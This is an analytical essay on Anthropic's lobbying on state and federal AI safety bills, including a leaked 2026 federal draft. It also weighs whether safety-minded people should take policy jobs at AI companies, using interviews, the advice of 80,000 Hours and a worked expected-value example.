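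Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, just after the state legislature passed it, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy at the time, wrote on X that the bill was too broad and might put smaller companies at risk. He also said that Anthropic had not taken an official position. According to Lawfare, Amodei later cited the RAISE Act and SB 53 as good examples of sparing smaller developers, because both applied only above $500 million in annual revenue. The version Clark criticised had set its threshold by spending on training instead, so the law had changed at least as much as the company's opinion of it. The episode shows that a company's most senior policy employee can publicly argue for narrowing a safety bill as well as for strengthening one.

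By 2026 Anthropic was supporting stricter state laws than its rivals would accept. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal had put Anthropic at odds with the other big companies. Two years earlier, Amodei had been uneasy about annual audits. Amodei says Anthropic also pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, and played a key role in passing one in Illinois.

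### The leaked federal draft

Anthropic's record in Washington looked different after 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The draft put Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published that summer, into legal language. The framework called for mandatory testing and audits of advanced models, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones.

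The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

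The preemption clause in the text Anthropic was circulating covered state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that it would override the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

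Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, developers could pay them, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

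Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Under the draft, the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The court would also decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

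Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that automate AI research. He also wrote that the two bills treated preemption in much the same way, except for the ban on states suspending models.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He made a concession on preemption, writing that any override of state safety laws should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and promising to revise the text to match the framework's intentions. But he pointed out that some members of Congress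 would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained.

Cimino conceded less on blocking. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never used the power, but he wanted courts to guard against abuse. He wrote that the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

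### Did the staff weaken the chief executive's position?

Amodei gave his own account in early December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation of Amodei's post.

Amodei wrote that he had not read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He thought the company had made a mistake in packaging the text like a complete bill and another in writing the preemption clause too broadly. He said Anthropic would in future support federal rules mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

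EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that Amodei said the team had exceeded its task. His full post doesn't support this. He wrote that he had told the team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework, and that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility.

The preemption clause is the best evidence that staff weakened their chief executive's position. Both Amodei and Cimino say it went further than the company intended, and Cimino said so in October, well before Amodei gave his account. But it doesn't show that the staff wanted a weaker law. They may have drafted carelessly, followed the FRONTIER Act, or offered Congress the concession that Cimino thought some members would demand.

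The blocking provision, which angered the critics at least as much, does not fit this explanation. Amodei defended the court process in December, arguing that agencies often become lax when they have unlimited power to block products and tend to be more rigorous when they must justify each decision to a court. So on this point the staff seem to have written what he wanted.

Anthropic also changed how it described the draft. In October a spokesperson told Politico that it represented Anthropic's framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). By December Amodei was describing it as not even a first draft. He knew about the criticism by October, when he replied to Calvin on X, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Amodei had good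 reason to play down the draft if he wanted to keep the trust of safety advocates, who disliked it, and nobody outside the company can check whether he had read it.

Amodei's account of SB 1047 matters more for judging the policy staff. He wrote that he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks, reading it repeatedly, asking other companies about their concerns, and sketching several alternative structures, which he discussed with the bill's authors. Anthropic's lawyers helped him turn one of these into a formal proposal, and he wrote most of the letter that went to the legislature. He also called Newsom to repeat the company's position.

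He had concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He did not count Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, as large. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

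If this is accurate, Dempsey signed a letter that was mainly the work of his chief executive, and a different state policy lead would probably have sent much the same letter. Policy staff would then have had little opportunity to moderate or weaken Anthropic's position on SB 1047. They may still have shaped Amodei's thinking before he started writing, which his account doesn't rule out.

Some of Amodei's account fits evidence from 2024. Dempsey's letter aimed to broaden support for the bill, and it mentioned that Amodei had helped write the Responsible Scaling Policy, so he was already in the habit of drafting such documents himself. His own word is the only evidence that he wrote the letter. He was answering people who accused Anthropic of saying one thing and lobbying for another, and it helped him with that audience to say he had worked hard for the strongest achievable bill. But 华尔街见闻's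 *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reported widespread anger that the head of a private company had been designing American laws. Wiener and his staff, who discussed the alternatives with Amodei at the time, are the outsiders best placed to confirm how much of the proposal was his.

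## The case for taking such jobs, and its critics

If Amodei's account of SB 1047 is accurate, Anthropic's state policy lead had little say over the company's main letter on the bill. People who favour taking policy jobs at AI companies can accept this and still think the jobs worthwhile, since a chief executive can't write every letter. Their case has four premises:

1. A company's commercial interest does not settle its position on a bill in advance.
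2. Policy staff help decide that position and don't only present it.
3. A safety-minded hire would act differently from the person who would otherwise have had the job, and would still do so after years at the company.
4. The gain exceeds the costs, which include lending the company credibility and skill, keeping quiet in public, and not working for a government or a campaign group.

The case fails if any one of these is false. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours substantially revised in August 2024, accepts the case only for some jobs. Its list of jobs that may do the most to reduce catastrophic risk includes some in governance research and advocacy. But 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid communications and most other business jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. Government affairs falls somewhere between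 these two groups, because a lobbyist may help shape some policies and also promote policies that other people shaped.

Critics of these jobs make two complaints. The first is that staff will find reasons to stay in a well-paid job and will stop noticing what is wrong with it. The second is that even an honest and stubborn person would have to argue for positions that executives chose, so proof of somebody's integrity answers only the first complaint.

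### Does commercial interest settle the position?

Companies under similar commercial pressure have taken different positions. OpenAI rejected SB 1047 outright, while Anthropic negotiated over it. OpenAI later supported state safety laws.

Outside experts also disagree about companies' motives. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper from the 2024 AIES conference on AI ethics, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, members of American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and experts in the European Union and Britain. A policy analyst thought some companies could sincerely put public health and safety first. A think tank leader agreed that some support for regulation was genuine, but warned that actors with more selfish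 aims could co-opt it. The former staffer gave a purely commercial explanation, saying that large companies want the law to require what they already do so that their competitors have to bear the same costs. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Critics reply that the differences between companies are shallow. Developing the most capable models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and the investors and cloud companies that provide them expect a return. A company that welcomed strict limits on its products could lose that backing to a less careful rival. It can still fund safety research, which often improves its products, but it has a financial reason to oppose a law that might block a release.

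Commercial pressure was growing by the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. 80,000 Hours expects commercial pressure to make these companies behave more alike.

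Commercial pressure rules out some positions but often leaves several open. Anthropic had commercial reasons both to oppose SB 1047, which threatened it with penalties, and to support it, because the bill would also have bound its rivals. Policy staff have the most influence when the commercial arguments are this closely balanced. The premise that they can moderate lobbying is therefore plausible for modest laws such as SB 53, but much less so for a law that would let a government keep a company's main product off the market.

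### Do policy staff decide anything?

A large company follows many bills, and its executives can't study them all. The staff who read a bill, choose which problems to report and draft the company's letter have some power over the outcome, even if someone more senior approves it. Anthropic's leaked federal draft is a possible example. If Amodei really hadn't read it, his staff had considerable freedom over its wording, though critics thought the result was too weak.

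80,000 Hours believes that AI companies were instrumental in President Biden's executive order on AI and that their governance staff contributed to it. This is some evidence that staff help write public policy. But it doesn't show that the staff changed their employers' minds, because the companies may have wanted the order anyway.

A later page from the same nonprofit, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, is more relevant. It says current OpenAI employees obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments" by raising concerns about the company's political activities, in public and in private. 80,000 Hours did not specify the commitments or say whether any of these employees worked on policy, and it was trying to persuade readers at AI companies to use their influence. Even if the account is accurate, it complicates the case for taking a policy job. If engineers can change a company's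 political conduct by complaining, a safety-minded person doesn't need to become a lobbyist to do it, and engineers may be harder to replace than lobbyists.

The main objection is that executives can veto what policy staff draft, and staff who know what their managers will reject soon stop proposing it. This can happen without anyone giving an order or acting in bad faith. Such a team would seem to agree with its employer about everything, both to outsiders and perhaps to its own members.

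Staff probably have the most influence over details and over bills that no executive cares much about, but executives did care about SB 1047. A sceptic could conclude that policy staff have the least influence on the most important bills. 80,000 Hours also advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus for someone whose work would be useful anyway. That advice suits a governance researcher better than a lobbyist, whose work is useful mainly if the company's position is good.

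### Who would have the job otherwise?

The replaceability argument holds that your impact in a job is only the difference between what you do and what the person hired in your place would have done. Halberstadt (2026) used it in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* to defend taking jobs in alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend. Halberstadt argued that refusing such a job won't slow the company down, because plenty of talented engineers want it, and that it will go to somebody "just as good as you" who doesn't care about the risk of human extinction.

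80,000 Hours finds weak the related argument that doing harmful work makes no difference because somebody else would have done it. A company that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case an extra hire means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would happen anyway.

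The disagreement is largely about skill. Halberstadt imagines a replacement who is equally able but cares less about safety, so a safety-minded candidate can only help by taking the job. But if that candidate is also more able, the company gets a better employee for everything it does, including work the candidate disapproves of. An alignment researcher can accept this because the work itself is meant to reduce risk, but a lobbyist's skill in persuading legislators is as useful for weakening a bill as for strengthening it.

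How much a replacement's views would differ depends on the company. Anthropic attracts many people who worry about AI risk, so the next candidate for a policy job there may well share the first one's views. OpenAI's latest state policy hires came mostly from other large technology companies, so someone from a safety campaign might have differed from them more. But a company that prefers experienced corporate lobbyists may not want advice on what to lobby for, so the companies where a replacement would differ most could also be the least willing to listen.

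The hire must also keep the views that set them apart. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues can change a person's views for reasons that person wouldn't endorse. The nonprofit thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. It also warns of "golden handcuffs", pay that makes it hard to leave.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, published an open letter on 8 October titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on with work he loved. He was an academic for most of those years, so high pay isn't the only thing that can distort a person's judgement. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, on an "atmosphere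 of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted that the race to build more powerful AI would go on.

Working at an AI company need not make people complacent. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly gave his own estimate of the danger, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. But all three were technical staff, and people whose worries slowly fade don't usually announce it.

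Halberstadt recommends stating publicly, before joining, what would make you resign. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends, savings and intellectual influences outside the company, and being ready to quit. A lobbyist could follow 80,000 Hours' advice fairly easily, but Halberstadt's is harder because legislators would know in advance which company positions the lobbyist might resign over.

### Credibility, silence and other work

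A policy employee with a record of caring about safety can make a company more persuasive. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, the former congressional staffer, described a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress both helpful information and points that suited their employer. A legislator listening to a former safety campaigner who now works for an AI company would have the same trouble telling the two apart.

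Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings with officials | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status, including technical expertise | 7 |
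| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes promoting a company's own practices as the starting point for regulation. The paper's example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 1047's safety and security protocols resembled. Governance researchers may therefore affect the law considerably without having any say over their company's lobbying letters. Some interviewees worried about companies shaping the debate this way, though Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

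The study can't show whether policy staff moderate lobbying. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews were done before the main fight over SB 1047. More importantly, the researchers looked only at harmful influence and excluded ways industry might benefit the public, so they would not have counted moderation even if it were common. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

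In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) similarly complains that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies. The movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied many of the people who work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, which came out of that movement, also warns of a conflict of interest when governance staff help to write the rules for their own employers and their competitors. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

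Defenders can answer that legislators need technical advice from somebody. Wei and colleagues themselves call industry participation essential to making policy. A safety-minded adviser may be more candid than a career lobbyist about what a model can do. That would help legislators, but only if the company lets its staff be candid when the facts hurt its case.

Candour in public is harder, but in September 2024 about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that it was feasible for companies to test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. Support for the bill inside the industry therefore went well beyond two dissenters from OpenAI.

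The signatures reveal much less about policy staff. Axios did not separate current employees from former ones, who had less to lose by signing. None of the three signatories it named worked in policy. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, Jan Leike had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill. The statement also came after the legislature had passed SB 1047, so it could influence Newsom but not the letters the companies had already sent.

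Employees seem to find it much easier to speak out when their leaders do. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current Anthropic employees among the signatories, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI, but no leaders of the three companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. The second request was milder, which may explain some of the difference.

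Policy staff are less free to speak their minds than most of their colleagues, because speaking for the company is part of their job. A lobbyist who publicly backed a bill that the company opposed could hardly keep representing it. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) criticised OpenAI's lobbying only after they had resigned. Even employees in other roles are careful about what they publish. Carlsmith (2025) wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in a personal capacity to explain a move into work on the character of Anthropic's models, but still showed the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it.

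Finally, someone who takes a company job gives up the work they would have done elsewhere. 80,000 Hours lists government AI institutes, think tanks and independent evaluators as alternatives, and notes that there are many more of them than before. Governments also struggle to match the companies' pay, so a skilled person may be harder to replace in government. Defenders can point out that a company job is good training for this work. Jade Leung, for example, led governance at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. But 80,000 Hours warns that employers who value independence may distrust applicants from AI companies, especially those who still own shares in them.

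Bengio urged researchers, not policy staff, to leave AI companies. He wrote that he was not passing judgement on those who stay, who have "real reasons to continue" because they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for nonprofits like LawZero, which he founded to build safer AI. Parts of his argument apply even more strongly to lobbyists, because a company can profit from safer products but seldom from a law that restricts them. But he also doubts that governments will regulate AI sufficiently in time, and if he is right, lobbying for a campaign group would achieve less as well.

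### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will oppose a safety bill unless its policy staff decide otherwise, and that they have a 20 percent chance of getting to decide. If they do, a safety-minded candidate for a government affairs job would support the bill, while the person likely to be hired instead would oppose it. The company's support would raise the bill's chance of becoming law by 10 percentage points.

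In the other 80 percent of cases, executives decide to oppose the bill and the candidate has to argue against it. Because the candidate is a slightly better lobbyist than the replacement, and more credible on safety, the bill's chance of success falls by 1 percentage point.

The expected gain is 20 percent of 10 points, or 2 points. The expected loss is 80 percent of 1 point, or 0.8 points. On balance, taking the job raises the bill's chance of passing by 1.2 points. The table shows how this result changes when only the chance that staff decide varies.

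| Chance that staff decide | Expected gain (points) | Expected loss (points) | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

If *p* is the chance that staff decide, the net effect is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, which is zero when *p* is one in eleven. When *p* is lower than that, a candidate who supports the bill makes it less likely to pass by taking the job. Lowering *p* reduces the bill's chances in two ways, because the candidate has fewer opportunities to change the company's position and spends more time defending it.

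Large enough changes in the other numbers would also reverse the result. With a 20 percent chance of deciding, this would happen if the candidate's extra skill hurt the bill by more than 2.5 points instead of 1. If the candidate's views drifted halfway towards the replacement's, so that the gain fell from 10 points to 5, the net effect would shrink to 0.2 points. If the candidate was no more effective than the replacement, as Halberstadt assumes about engineers, there would be no loss, and even a tiny chance of deciding would produce a net gain.

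A positive result justifies taking the job only if the person couldn't achieve more elsewhere. If the same person could raise the bill's chance by 2 points at a campaign group, the company job would be the worse choice even at 20 percent. For a governance researcher who never lobbies, both the loss and the chance of deciding the company's position would probably be smaller.

The chance that staff decide is also the number outsiders know least about. A candidate can try to narrow it down before accepting a job by asking for an example of a bill on which the policy team changed the company's position. It would be wise to check the answer with a former employee, since 80,000 Hours points out that the people who stay at a company tend to be those who believe in its decisions.
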